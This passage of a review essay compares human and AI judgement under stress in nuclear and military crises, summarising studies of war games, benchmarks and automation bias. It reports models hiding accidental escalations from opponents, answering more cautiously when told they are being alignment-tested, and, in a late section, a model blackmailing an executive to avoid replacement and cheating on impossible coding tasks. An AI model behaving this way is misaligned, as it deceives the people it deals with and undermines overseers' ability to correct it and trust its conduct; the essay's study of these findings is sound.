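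Damasio proposed that people learn to associate a type of choice with the bodily feelings that followed it, such as a tightening stomach after a loss. When they consider a similar choice, the feeling returns, or the brain simulates it without involving the body. This "somatic marker" steers them away from some options before they reason about them, so they have fewer to think through. Elliot could still reason, but on this theory his injury had cut him off from the markers, so no option felt better or worse than another.

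The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks differ:

| Decks | Win on each card | Total losses over ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gained |

Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D, while patients like Elliot keep returning to A and B. In a 1997 experiment, the researchers also measured how much players sweated. Before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, healthy players began to avoid them and to sweat more when about to draw from them. The patients showed no such warning response. Some patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The experiment included only ten healthy players and six patients.

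Later studies challenged both halves of this account. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so they may not have needed an unconscious signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) looked at the order of the cards. The bad decks begin with several large wins, so players have to abandon an early preference. These patients find that hard, for reasons that may have little to do with bodily feelings. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that losses came early, the patients did as well as healthy people. People with a disease that blocks most bodily responses to emotion can also do well at the task.

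Feeling less emotion can be an advantage. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues offered players 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. Each bet gained 25 cents on average, so the best strategy was to bet every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion took 84% of the bets. Healthy players took only 58%, partly because a loss made them wary of the next bet, and they won less money.

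People who lose part of their emotional life through brain damage therefore make some decisions worse and others better. We can also learn little about machines from this evidence. A short program that averaged the winnings from each deck would soon learn to avoid A and B without feeling anything, but someone would have to set money as its goal. Emotions help people decide what matters as well as how to get it, and a robot would depend on its designers to decide what matters.

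### Revenge and deterrence

Arkin lists the desire for revenge among the causes of atrocities, which makes it an obvious emotion to remove from a military decision-maker, but it may also help to prevent nuclear war. If an enemy expected a purely rational leader to see no point in retaliating, it would have less reason not to attack. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, argue that attackers seldom expect this because everyone understands revenge, so they assume that victims will strike back even when it would gain them nothing.

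McDermott and colleagues think that revenge evolved to deter attacks. In small groups of early humans, someone known to avenge every injury, whatever the consequences, would have been riskier to attack than someone who stopped to calculate whether revenge was worthwhile. The avenger doesn't need to think about deterrence, because revenge itself feels rewarding. Brain scans give this some support. APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011) describes a Swiss study of people whose partners had cheated them in a money game. When they considered punishing those partners, activity rose in a part of the brain that processes rewards. The satisfaction may not last, since other studies that McDermott and colleagues cite found that most people felt worse after retaliating.

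They also separate revenge from ordinary anger. On their account, an angry person punishes in proportion to the injury and wants the offender to behave better, while revenge comes from hatred and aims to make the enemy suffer. They cite an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict in which making people angry increased their support for compromise and making them feel hatred reduced it. Removing anger from a negotiator could therefore remove a motive for settling a dispute.

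The claim that revenge makes retaliation nearly certain is hard to test. The brain studies involved small sums of money, and nobody has observed a leader who has just lost their country. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, was one of the ministers who would have decided whether to retaliate if a Soviet attack had killed the prime minister. He said decades later that he would not have ordered it.

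Deterrence may not need certainty, however. An attacker who weighs up the consequences should hold back if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it, L is the loss that retaliation would cause and G is the gain from attacking. If the loss would be 100 times the gain, any chance above 1% is enough. Soviet leaders couldn't know what Healey would do, and that doubt may have been sufficient. On this reasoning, a fairly calm leader can deter an attack almost as well as a vengeful one, as long as the enemy can't be sure of the leader's restraint.

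A machine with no desire for revenge could also deter an attack if it was programmed to retaliate and the enemy knew this. McDermott and colleagues say a threat can be believable without a vengeful leader if the policy makes retaliation dependable, automatic and irreversible. They mention the Soviet dead hand as an attempt to do this, but consider such systems unnecessary because human vengefulness already makes the threat believable.

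The threat of revenge doesn't deter people who don't expect to suffer from it, such as terrorists who can't be found or are willing to die. The desire for revenge can also make leaders treat an enemy as beyond persuasion when a bargain is still possible. It deters only before an attack, and if a false alarm convinces a vengeful leader that missiles are on their way, it gives the leader a reason to launch.

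## How can human and machine judgement be compared fairly?

Researchers can show that stress impairs judgement by comparing stressed people with calm ones, but to show that a machine would decide better, they would have to compare it with stressed people. Suppose stress lowers an officer's accuracy from 90% to 86%. A machine that scores 95% on the same cases is more accurate than the officer, stressed or calm, and one that scores 80% is less accurate in both cases. Stress changes which of them is more accurate only if the machine scores between 86% and 90%.

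### What a fair test requires

A fair test gives the person and the machine the same information, the same options and the same penalties for error. It puts the person under realistic pressure, gives the machine cases unlike those it was trained on, and scores both against an agreed right answer.

People and machines take in information differently, so giving both the same facts can still favour one of them. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone advises limiting machines in the ways people are limited, limiting people in the ways machines are limited, and adapting the task to each. He also distinguishes performance from competence, according to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. An officer who misreads a cluttered screen performs badly but may still be able to judge the contact.

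Removing clutter from the display makes sense for a scientist who wants to know whether people or machines reason better from the same evidence. An armed force deciding what to buy should keep the clutter if its officers will have to use that display. The large screens used by the captain of the Vincennes did not show altitude. Testing him on a display that did would have been a fairer test of his judgement, but it would have been a poor way to predict what his ship would do.

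A fair comparison gives the human and the machine the same options and the same guidance on which errors matter most. An officer who may wait for another radar sweep has an advantage over a machine that must answer at once. A machine tuned to miss no threats and an officer told never to hit an airliner will make different mistakes, even if they are equally good at telling threats from airliners. Some of the differences between doctors and diagnostic formulas probably arise this way.

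Few studies test people under realistic pressure. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that much of the research comparing people directly with risk-scoring software used laypeople recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant and earned money for accurate predictions. A military test would need trained officers, a short deadline and some fear. It would also need to put the machine in difficult conditions, such as jammed radar and an enemy trying to deceive it.

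A fair comparison needs unfamiliar cases because a machine may already have seen the answers to familiar ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older language models to forecast events that had already happened, some as early as 2019. On 27% of the questions, all three models were nearly certain and right, which suggests the answers were in their training data. Without those questions, the best model's error score rose from 0.161 to 0.212. Part of that rise would occur even if the models had memorised nothing, because Spiro removed questions they had got right, so the figures can't show how much they had memorised.

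War also produces situations that nobody has met before. Epoch AI had language models play a complex board game and found that newer models outscored older ones because they played better from the start. It found no sign that models had improved over the past year at learning as they played. One board game is slim evidence about combat, but a test made only of standard attacks would miss a weakness in learning from unfamiliar situations.

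A fair test is much easier to build for identifying an attack than for deciding how to respond to one, because identification questions, such as whether an aircraft is an airliner or a fighter, have an agreed right answer. The right choice about whether to retaliate depends on the decision-maker's aims, and scoring that choice by its outcome would reward luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of language models' choices, concluded that a key of correct choices could not credibly be produced under realistic experimental conditions.

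### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions of outcomes such as students' grades and parole violations with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes Daniel Kahneman as saying that clinicians reacted with "hostility and disbelief". Meehl's comparison met one of the main conditions for fairness because, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* notes, the formulas used the same cues as the people.

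William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies comparing professionals' predictions with those of a formula in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 65. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas.

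Consistency is a more likely explanation for this result than emotion, since most of these professionals were working in ordinary conditions. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person weighs them a little differently each time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual clinicians' diagnoses, and the formulas were usually slightly more accurate than the clinicians.

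Meehl also described a case in which a formula fails. If it predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule the formula. Khrushchev's visit to New York during the 1960 moon alarm was a fact of this kind, because the radar had no data on where the Soviet leader was. However, experts also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

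### A judge, a formula and real arrests

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge with software on real cases. When police arrest someone there, the judge either releases the person on a promise to return or requires cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from a formula based on age and criminal history.

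Seeing the formula's recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not detectably reduce mistakes. The formula alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

Whether the judge or the formula was better overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The data favoured the judge if an unnecessary bail order does at least 1.78 times as much harm as releasing someone who then commits a crime. At lower ratios the data showed no clear difference, and the formula was not better at any ratio tested. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, also did worse than the judge, though that result is weak evidence about current models.

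This doesn't contradict Grove's result, because the judge could use facts that the formula lacked. The trial compared two ways of running a court and didn't test whether the judge or the formula was better at weighing the same evidence.

The trial also had to deal with a problem statisticians call selective labels. Once a judge orders bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst the formula could have done, given the outcomes they couldn't observe. The same problem arises when a commander strikes first, because nobody can then find out whether the enemy would have attacked.

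### Forecasters against bots

Forecasting tournaments come closer to a fair test. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting site, had ten professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same 99 questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. A team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, well within the margin of error. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had been 20 points behind. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

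The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 about a different set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those AI systems were compared with human scores from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. It does not apply to the Metaculus rounds, in which people and bots forecast the same new events.

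These results are good evidence that current AI can judge political and economic uncertainty about as well as skilled people. However, the forecasters were not in danger and did not have to act on the probabilities they gave.

### Why launch decisions are different

Nuclear warning produces very few scored decisions, all of them about false alarms, whereas courts and forecasting sites produce hundreds or thousands. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the US missile-warning system after six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980. Such alarms only help to estimate how often the system errs in peacetime. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that with so little evidence the probabilities may be "fuzzy".

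Simulations can supply the missing attacks. Machines have an advantage here because a computer can work through 100,000 invented alarms, which no president could do. But people have to invent the alarms, and they may leave out causes they haven't thought of. The designers of the Greenland radar, for example, would presumably have left out echoes from the moon.

Good results on cases with known outcomes may also be a poor guide to performance on cases with unknown outcomes. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines models trained to predict whether patients would recover after cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether some of the patients would have recovered, for instance because doctors had withdrawn life support. Models that did about equally well on patients with known outcomes made drastically different predictions for these patients. Two warning systems with the same score in exercises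 could likewise disagree about the first real attack.

### What an imperfect check is worth

A hypothetical example can show how much a fallible officer adds to a good machine. Suppose that one assessment in 100,000 concerns a real attack, and that a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and wrongly raises the alarm in 0.1% of other cases. In 100 million assessments there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 999 of them. The 99,999,000 harmless events would set off 99,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

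Suppose an officer checks every alarm, and every alarm the officer passes leads to a launch. Suppose also that a calm officer passes 10% of false alarms and rejects 10% of real attacks, while a stressed officer passes 30% of false alarms and rejects 20% of real attacks.

| Officer | Wrongful launches | Wrongful launches prevented | Detected attacks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
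| Stressed | 30,000 | 70% | 200 |
| Always defers to the machine | 99,999 | 0% | 0 |

Stress triples the number of wrongful launches, which is a strong reason to keep officers rested and calm. But removing the stressed officer and launching on every alarm would cause more than three times as many wrongful launches as leaving that officer in place.

The stressed officer also rejects some real attacks, but prevents about 350 wrongful launches for each one. The check is therefore worth keeping unless rejecting a real attack does more than 350 times as much harm as launching by mistake. So large a difference is hard to imagine for a country whose submarines could still retaliate later.

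The answer changes when attacks are common. If 100,000 of a million assessments concerned real attacks, as they might for a ship under regular fire, the same stressed officer would prevent 630 wrongful shots but reject almost 20,000 real attacks. The check would then be worth having only if a wrongful shot did about 32 times as much harm as a missed attack.

Even with the calm officer deciding, about 92% of approved nuclear launches would be wrongful. A safe system would need further checks or a rule against launching on warning at all.

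### When checks fail together

The calculation assumes that the officer can reject 70% or 90% of the harmless events that have already triggered the sensor. These events are likely to be the ones that look most like attacks. An officer who sees only the sensor's display may also mistake them for attacks, even if he judges harmless events well in general.

A second machine has the same problem. Suppose a launch requires alarms from two sensors, each with the accuracy given above:

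| Second sensor | False alarms remaining | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, fooled by the same events | 99,999 | 1% |
| Shares the cause of 1% of false alarms, otherwise independent | About 1,100 | 48% |
| Fully independent | About 100 | 91% |

A second sensor that exactly copies the first adds nothing, while a fully independent one removes 99.9% of false alarms and misses only one more attack in a thousand. If the two sensors share the cause of just one false alarm in a hundred, eleven times as many false alarms remain as with full independence.

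Language models from different companies are far from independent. Spiro found that the forecasting errors of the three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That figure is too high as a measure of the models' dependence, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty because researchers can count how often models pick the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Weaker models can also lower a vote's accuracy, which probably helps explain why a team of all 274 bots in the summer Metaculus round did much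 worse than the best ten. Combining a few good bots may still help. In the spring round, teams of two to ten scored slightly better than the top bot alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models were individually accurate, or when they shared a developer or basic design. An armed force that bought the two most accurate models could therefore have two that fail on the same cases.

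People may also share some of these errors, because language models learn from human writing. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did. The comparison covered only five areas, so the overlap could be a coincidence. If the pattern holds, an officer would be a less independent check on a language model than on a radar. Separate evidence would help more than another opinion on the same data, as it did in the 1979 alarm.

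## How do AI models behave in simulated crises?

How often a large language model uses nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, used them in fewer than 2% of its answers in one study but in almost every run of another. Few of these studies include human players, and none has an agreed right answer, so they don't meet the conditions for a fair comparison with people. They still show what models tend to choose and how easily those choices change.

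### Payne's nuclear war game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn had three phases:

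1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. **Decision.** It chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. A model wrote its assessment before choosing its move, and the text from each phase fed into the next. That order makes the reasoning easier to study, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the choice.

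The models picked from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so the rules rewarded escalation. Payne also gave any nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended.

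| Highest level reached in a game | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which an enemy attack was imminent and whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. One of those actions was a final warning, and the other was already a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited to military targets".

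Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. After 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", the opponent backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time.

The models' response to accidents is harder to dismiss as a product of the scoring. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and the models could have explained them in their public statements, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Vasili Arkhipov feared a similar misreading aboard the submarine B-59.

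### What the 95% figure counted

News coverage of the study focused on the 95% figure. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in its headline but also quotes Payne applying it to tactical use. Payne's paper gives 95% for both signalling and tactical use.

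Only the figure for signalling is reliable. In 20 games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne's count of tactical use includes every action scored at 450 or more, but two of those actions, scored at 850 and 950, are only threats. On three occasions, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with nuclear use is therefore at most 95%.

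AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". That figure is a share of games, each of which contained many decisions. Payne lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more. So at most 70 of about 650 choices, or 11%, were at 450 or above.

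The AI Frontiers commentary criticizes the attention such studies get. It argues that no government is likely to let an AI model decide on a nuclear launch, and that arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons are more realistic dangers. But it also says a New York Post headline was accurate in describing AI models as more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's study can't support that comparison, because no people played the game.

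### Why the deadline mattered

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, but six of them ended well before the deadline because one side had already won. The highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's median was about 850 in both groups. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against the other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one.

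GPT-5.2's escalation at the deadline may have been a sensible response to the rules, even though it looks like a machine version of panic. The deadline fixed when the game would end but did not give the model any less time to think. A player who is behind on the last turn has no later chance to catch up and, unlike a real leader, does not have to face the enemy's retaliation the next day. GPT-5.2 gave the first of these reasons when it used a nuclear weapon on the last turn of one game, writing that there was "no future turn to recover".

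The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games were about keeping allies and rising and declining powers. Some of the games with deadlines included warnings of a first strike or the overthrow of the government, and one included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 faced the first-strike story without an enforced deadline and de-escalated. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

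Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games to its training, in which people rate the model's answers and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If raters dislike aggressive answers, the model may learn a strong reluctance to escalate that a desperate enough situation can still overcome. This explanation is plausible, but Payne could not test it without access to OpenAI's training records.

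### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Models chose nuclear use far less often in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It used 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, a model advised a named country and picked one of five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

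In the escalation scenarios, the models chose one of the two nuclear options 8% to 23% of the time, with ERNIE (from the Chinese company Baidu) the lowest and GLM (from Z.ai) the highest. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A language model used in this way lacks the consistency that probably helped simple formulas beat professionals. Some of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Lowering it would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more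 cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and chose nuclear use most often.

In one version, Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear choices in three models, by 8.3 percentage points in DeepSeek, 4.2 in GPT-5.2 and 4.1 in GLM. Because the sentences always appeared together, the increase could have come from the threat or from the suggestion of a strike. Suggestions also affect people. Sharon Weiner found that more of them declined to launch after she had listed declining as an option.

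The country a model was advising made a bigger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war to deter a conventional attack.

A fixed list of options can also push a model towards an answer it would not otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small check, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. Many of the alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

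### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of the prompt affects models' advice. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game about controlling a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, did not, so a launch would win the game at once with no risk of retaliation. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it never mentioned civilians. Each model played each version 30 times.

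| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is losing and can win only by launching | 97% | 90% |
| The two sides are level | 93% | 17% |
| Alpha is far ahead and doesn't need to launch | 40% | 0% |

Two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 13% of runs in Japanese, 53% in English, and every run in French and Portuguese. The other five models launched in most runs whatever the language.

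A second experiment separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. With Alpha far ahead, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Given a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. The results are also fragile, since just telling the model to reason in English, when the prompt was already in English, raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

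When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned civilian deaths or the moral cost of a launch. In English, too, it launched less often when it used moral language. In the 30 English runs with Alpha far ahead, Claude launched in one of the 13 with such language and in 11 of the 17 without it. The language may have influenced the choice, or both may have had the same cause. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki shaped the associations that models learned, although the models' explanations almost never mentioned either city. The translations may also have differed slightly in tone, since a Claude model produced them, but that can't explain why reasoning in Japanese also reduced launches when the prompt was in English.

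### One model, four results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results show how much the test itself matters.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Recommend a course of action | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory over up to 40 turns | Reached 450+ in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Hold more territory when time ran out | Reached 450+ in 8 of 8 games |
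| Touchent | Win, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, because each of Payne's games gave the model many chances to escalate. Even so, they differ too much for a single figure to describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons. It launched most often where the instructions made winning the only aim and attached no penalty to killing people. If only winning mattered, launching was the right move for Alpha when nothing else could win. It is alarming how readily the model acted on that aim. A military that used such a model for decision support would have to state everything it cared about, including things a human adviser would take for granted.

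### When the model knows it is a test

Models may also behave differently when someone openly tests their values. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. These included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than any model in the other studies. Each scenario set the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost to either low or high.

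The models rated their willingness at 20.7 on average. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The factors that influenced the answers also seemed to change. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mostly because success and public support had less effect than before, and there was only weak evidence that civilian deaths had more.

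The sentence may have hinted at which answer the tester wanted, much as a person might answer differently after hearing that an interview was about ethics. This doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a buyer who assessed a model only in an obvious safety test could easily overestimate its restraint. The scenarios included no death tolls, so the results also don't show whether models have anything like psychic numbing.

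### Models and people in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made the best-known direct comparison of human experts and language models in a simulated crisis. They had 214 national security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models, including GPT-4, simulate the teams' decisions. The models agreed with the experts on many actions but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Payne's summary that the models were "significantly more aggressive" slightly overstates this finding.

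The simulated teams were also poor imitations of real ones. Their members agreed with each other too easily, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A simulation in which nobody argues can't reproduce Kennedy's first week of discussions over Cuba. The models tested are now several generations old, and the game had no nuclear options, so the study provides little evidence about how a current model would compare with experts in a nuclear crisis.

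More recently, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with students instead of experts. Six models received the same briefings and choices that groups of US graduate students had received in four training exercises. Three exercises concerned international tensions over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth concerned a wildfire.

In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17% to 33% of the time, and the models were hardly better than chance at predicting the students' choices by the second round. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. However, the models' explanations were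 mostly about stability and cooperation, so the tone of a recommendation may be a poor guide to how aggressive it is.

Disagreeing with students doesn't make a model wrong. The study doesn't report how often two groups of students would have disagreed with each other, and they might have done so nearly as often as the model disagreed with them. Since the students were in a classroom, the comparison can't show whether a model would decide better than a frightened person.

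### Are the models free of emotion?

A common argument for using machines in war is that they feel no fear or anger, but Payne suggests that a lack of fear might also make them more dangerous. The horror many people feel at nuclear weapons may be part of why no country has used one since 1945. In Payne's games, Claude and Gemini mostly discussed using nuclear weapons as a practical matter. But a lack of fear can't fully explain how the models behaved in the games, because models almost always avoided nuclear use in the benchmark. Another possible reason Payne gives is that the models learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

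Emotion may also affect language models, because they may learn to imitate how feelings influence what people write and do. Whether a model feels anything is a separate question that none of the experiments on this subject can settle.

Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire designed for people, with scores from 20 to 80. Its average score was about 31 at first, about 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, including combat, and about 44 when relaxation exercises followed the accounts. These scores measure only the model's questionnaire answers, which may simply have continued the tone of the text it had just read. The experiment didn't test whether the model's decisions changed.

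A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents* (2025), did test decisions. Three models, including GPT-5, shopped for groceries on a fixed budget and chose less healthy food after reading traumatic stories. The stories were unrelated to the shopping, so the effect resembles that of incidental emotion in people. It suggests that a distressing report early in a long conversation could influence a model's later advice on something else, though choosing groceries is very different from assessing a missile warning.

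Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the activity that went with each emotion. They then checked whether the same patterns appeared in other situations. As a user described taking larger doses of a painkiller, for example, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

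The researchers artificially strengthened or weakened the patterns to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it to zero. In another test, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, and strengthening "desperate" made it cheat far more often. Sometimes it cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a commander could not reliably tell from a model's tone whether such a pattern was influencing its advice.

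This is better evidence than the questionnaire because changing the patterns changed what the model did, but it doesn't show that the model felt desperate. The patterns mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, including the emotions of fictional characters, rather than a lasting mood. The artificial changes may also have been stronger than any that occur in normal use, although the "desperate" pattern did rise on its own when the model was about to resort to blackmail.

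The experiments involved an office and programming tasks, so they can't show what these patterns would do in a military crisis. They do weaken the assumption that a language model is immune to pressure because it has no body or hormones. They also suggest that removing a model's emotion-like states could make its behavior worse. Weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common, as if nervousness had been restraining the model. Moderately strengthening the "angry" pattern also made blackmail more common, but strengthening it further led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage.

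## What happens when a person under pressure relies on a machine's advice?

Armed forces mostly use AI to advise people rather than to decide for them, so many military judgements are made by a person and a machine together. Both contribute only if the officer accepts some of the machine's recommendations and rejects others. Knowing which to reject takes time and attention that a person under pressure may not have.

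### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads a person either to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

Time pressure and a heavy workload encourage automation bias because checking advice takes effort. In a 1993 flight-simulator experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants often missed the system's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but not when monitoring was their only task. A very reliable machine can make this worse, because checking its advice seems a waste of time after many correct answers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is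 Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

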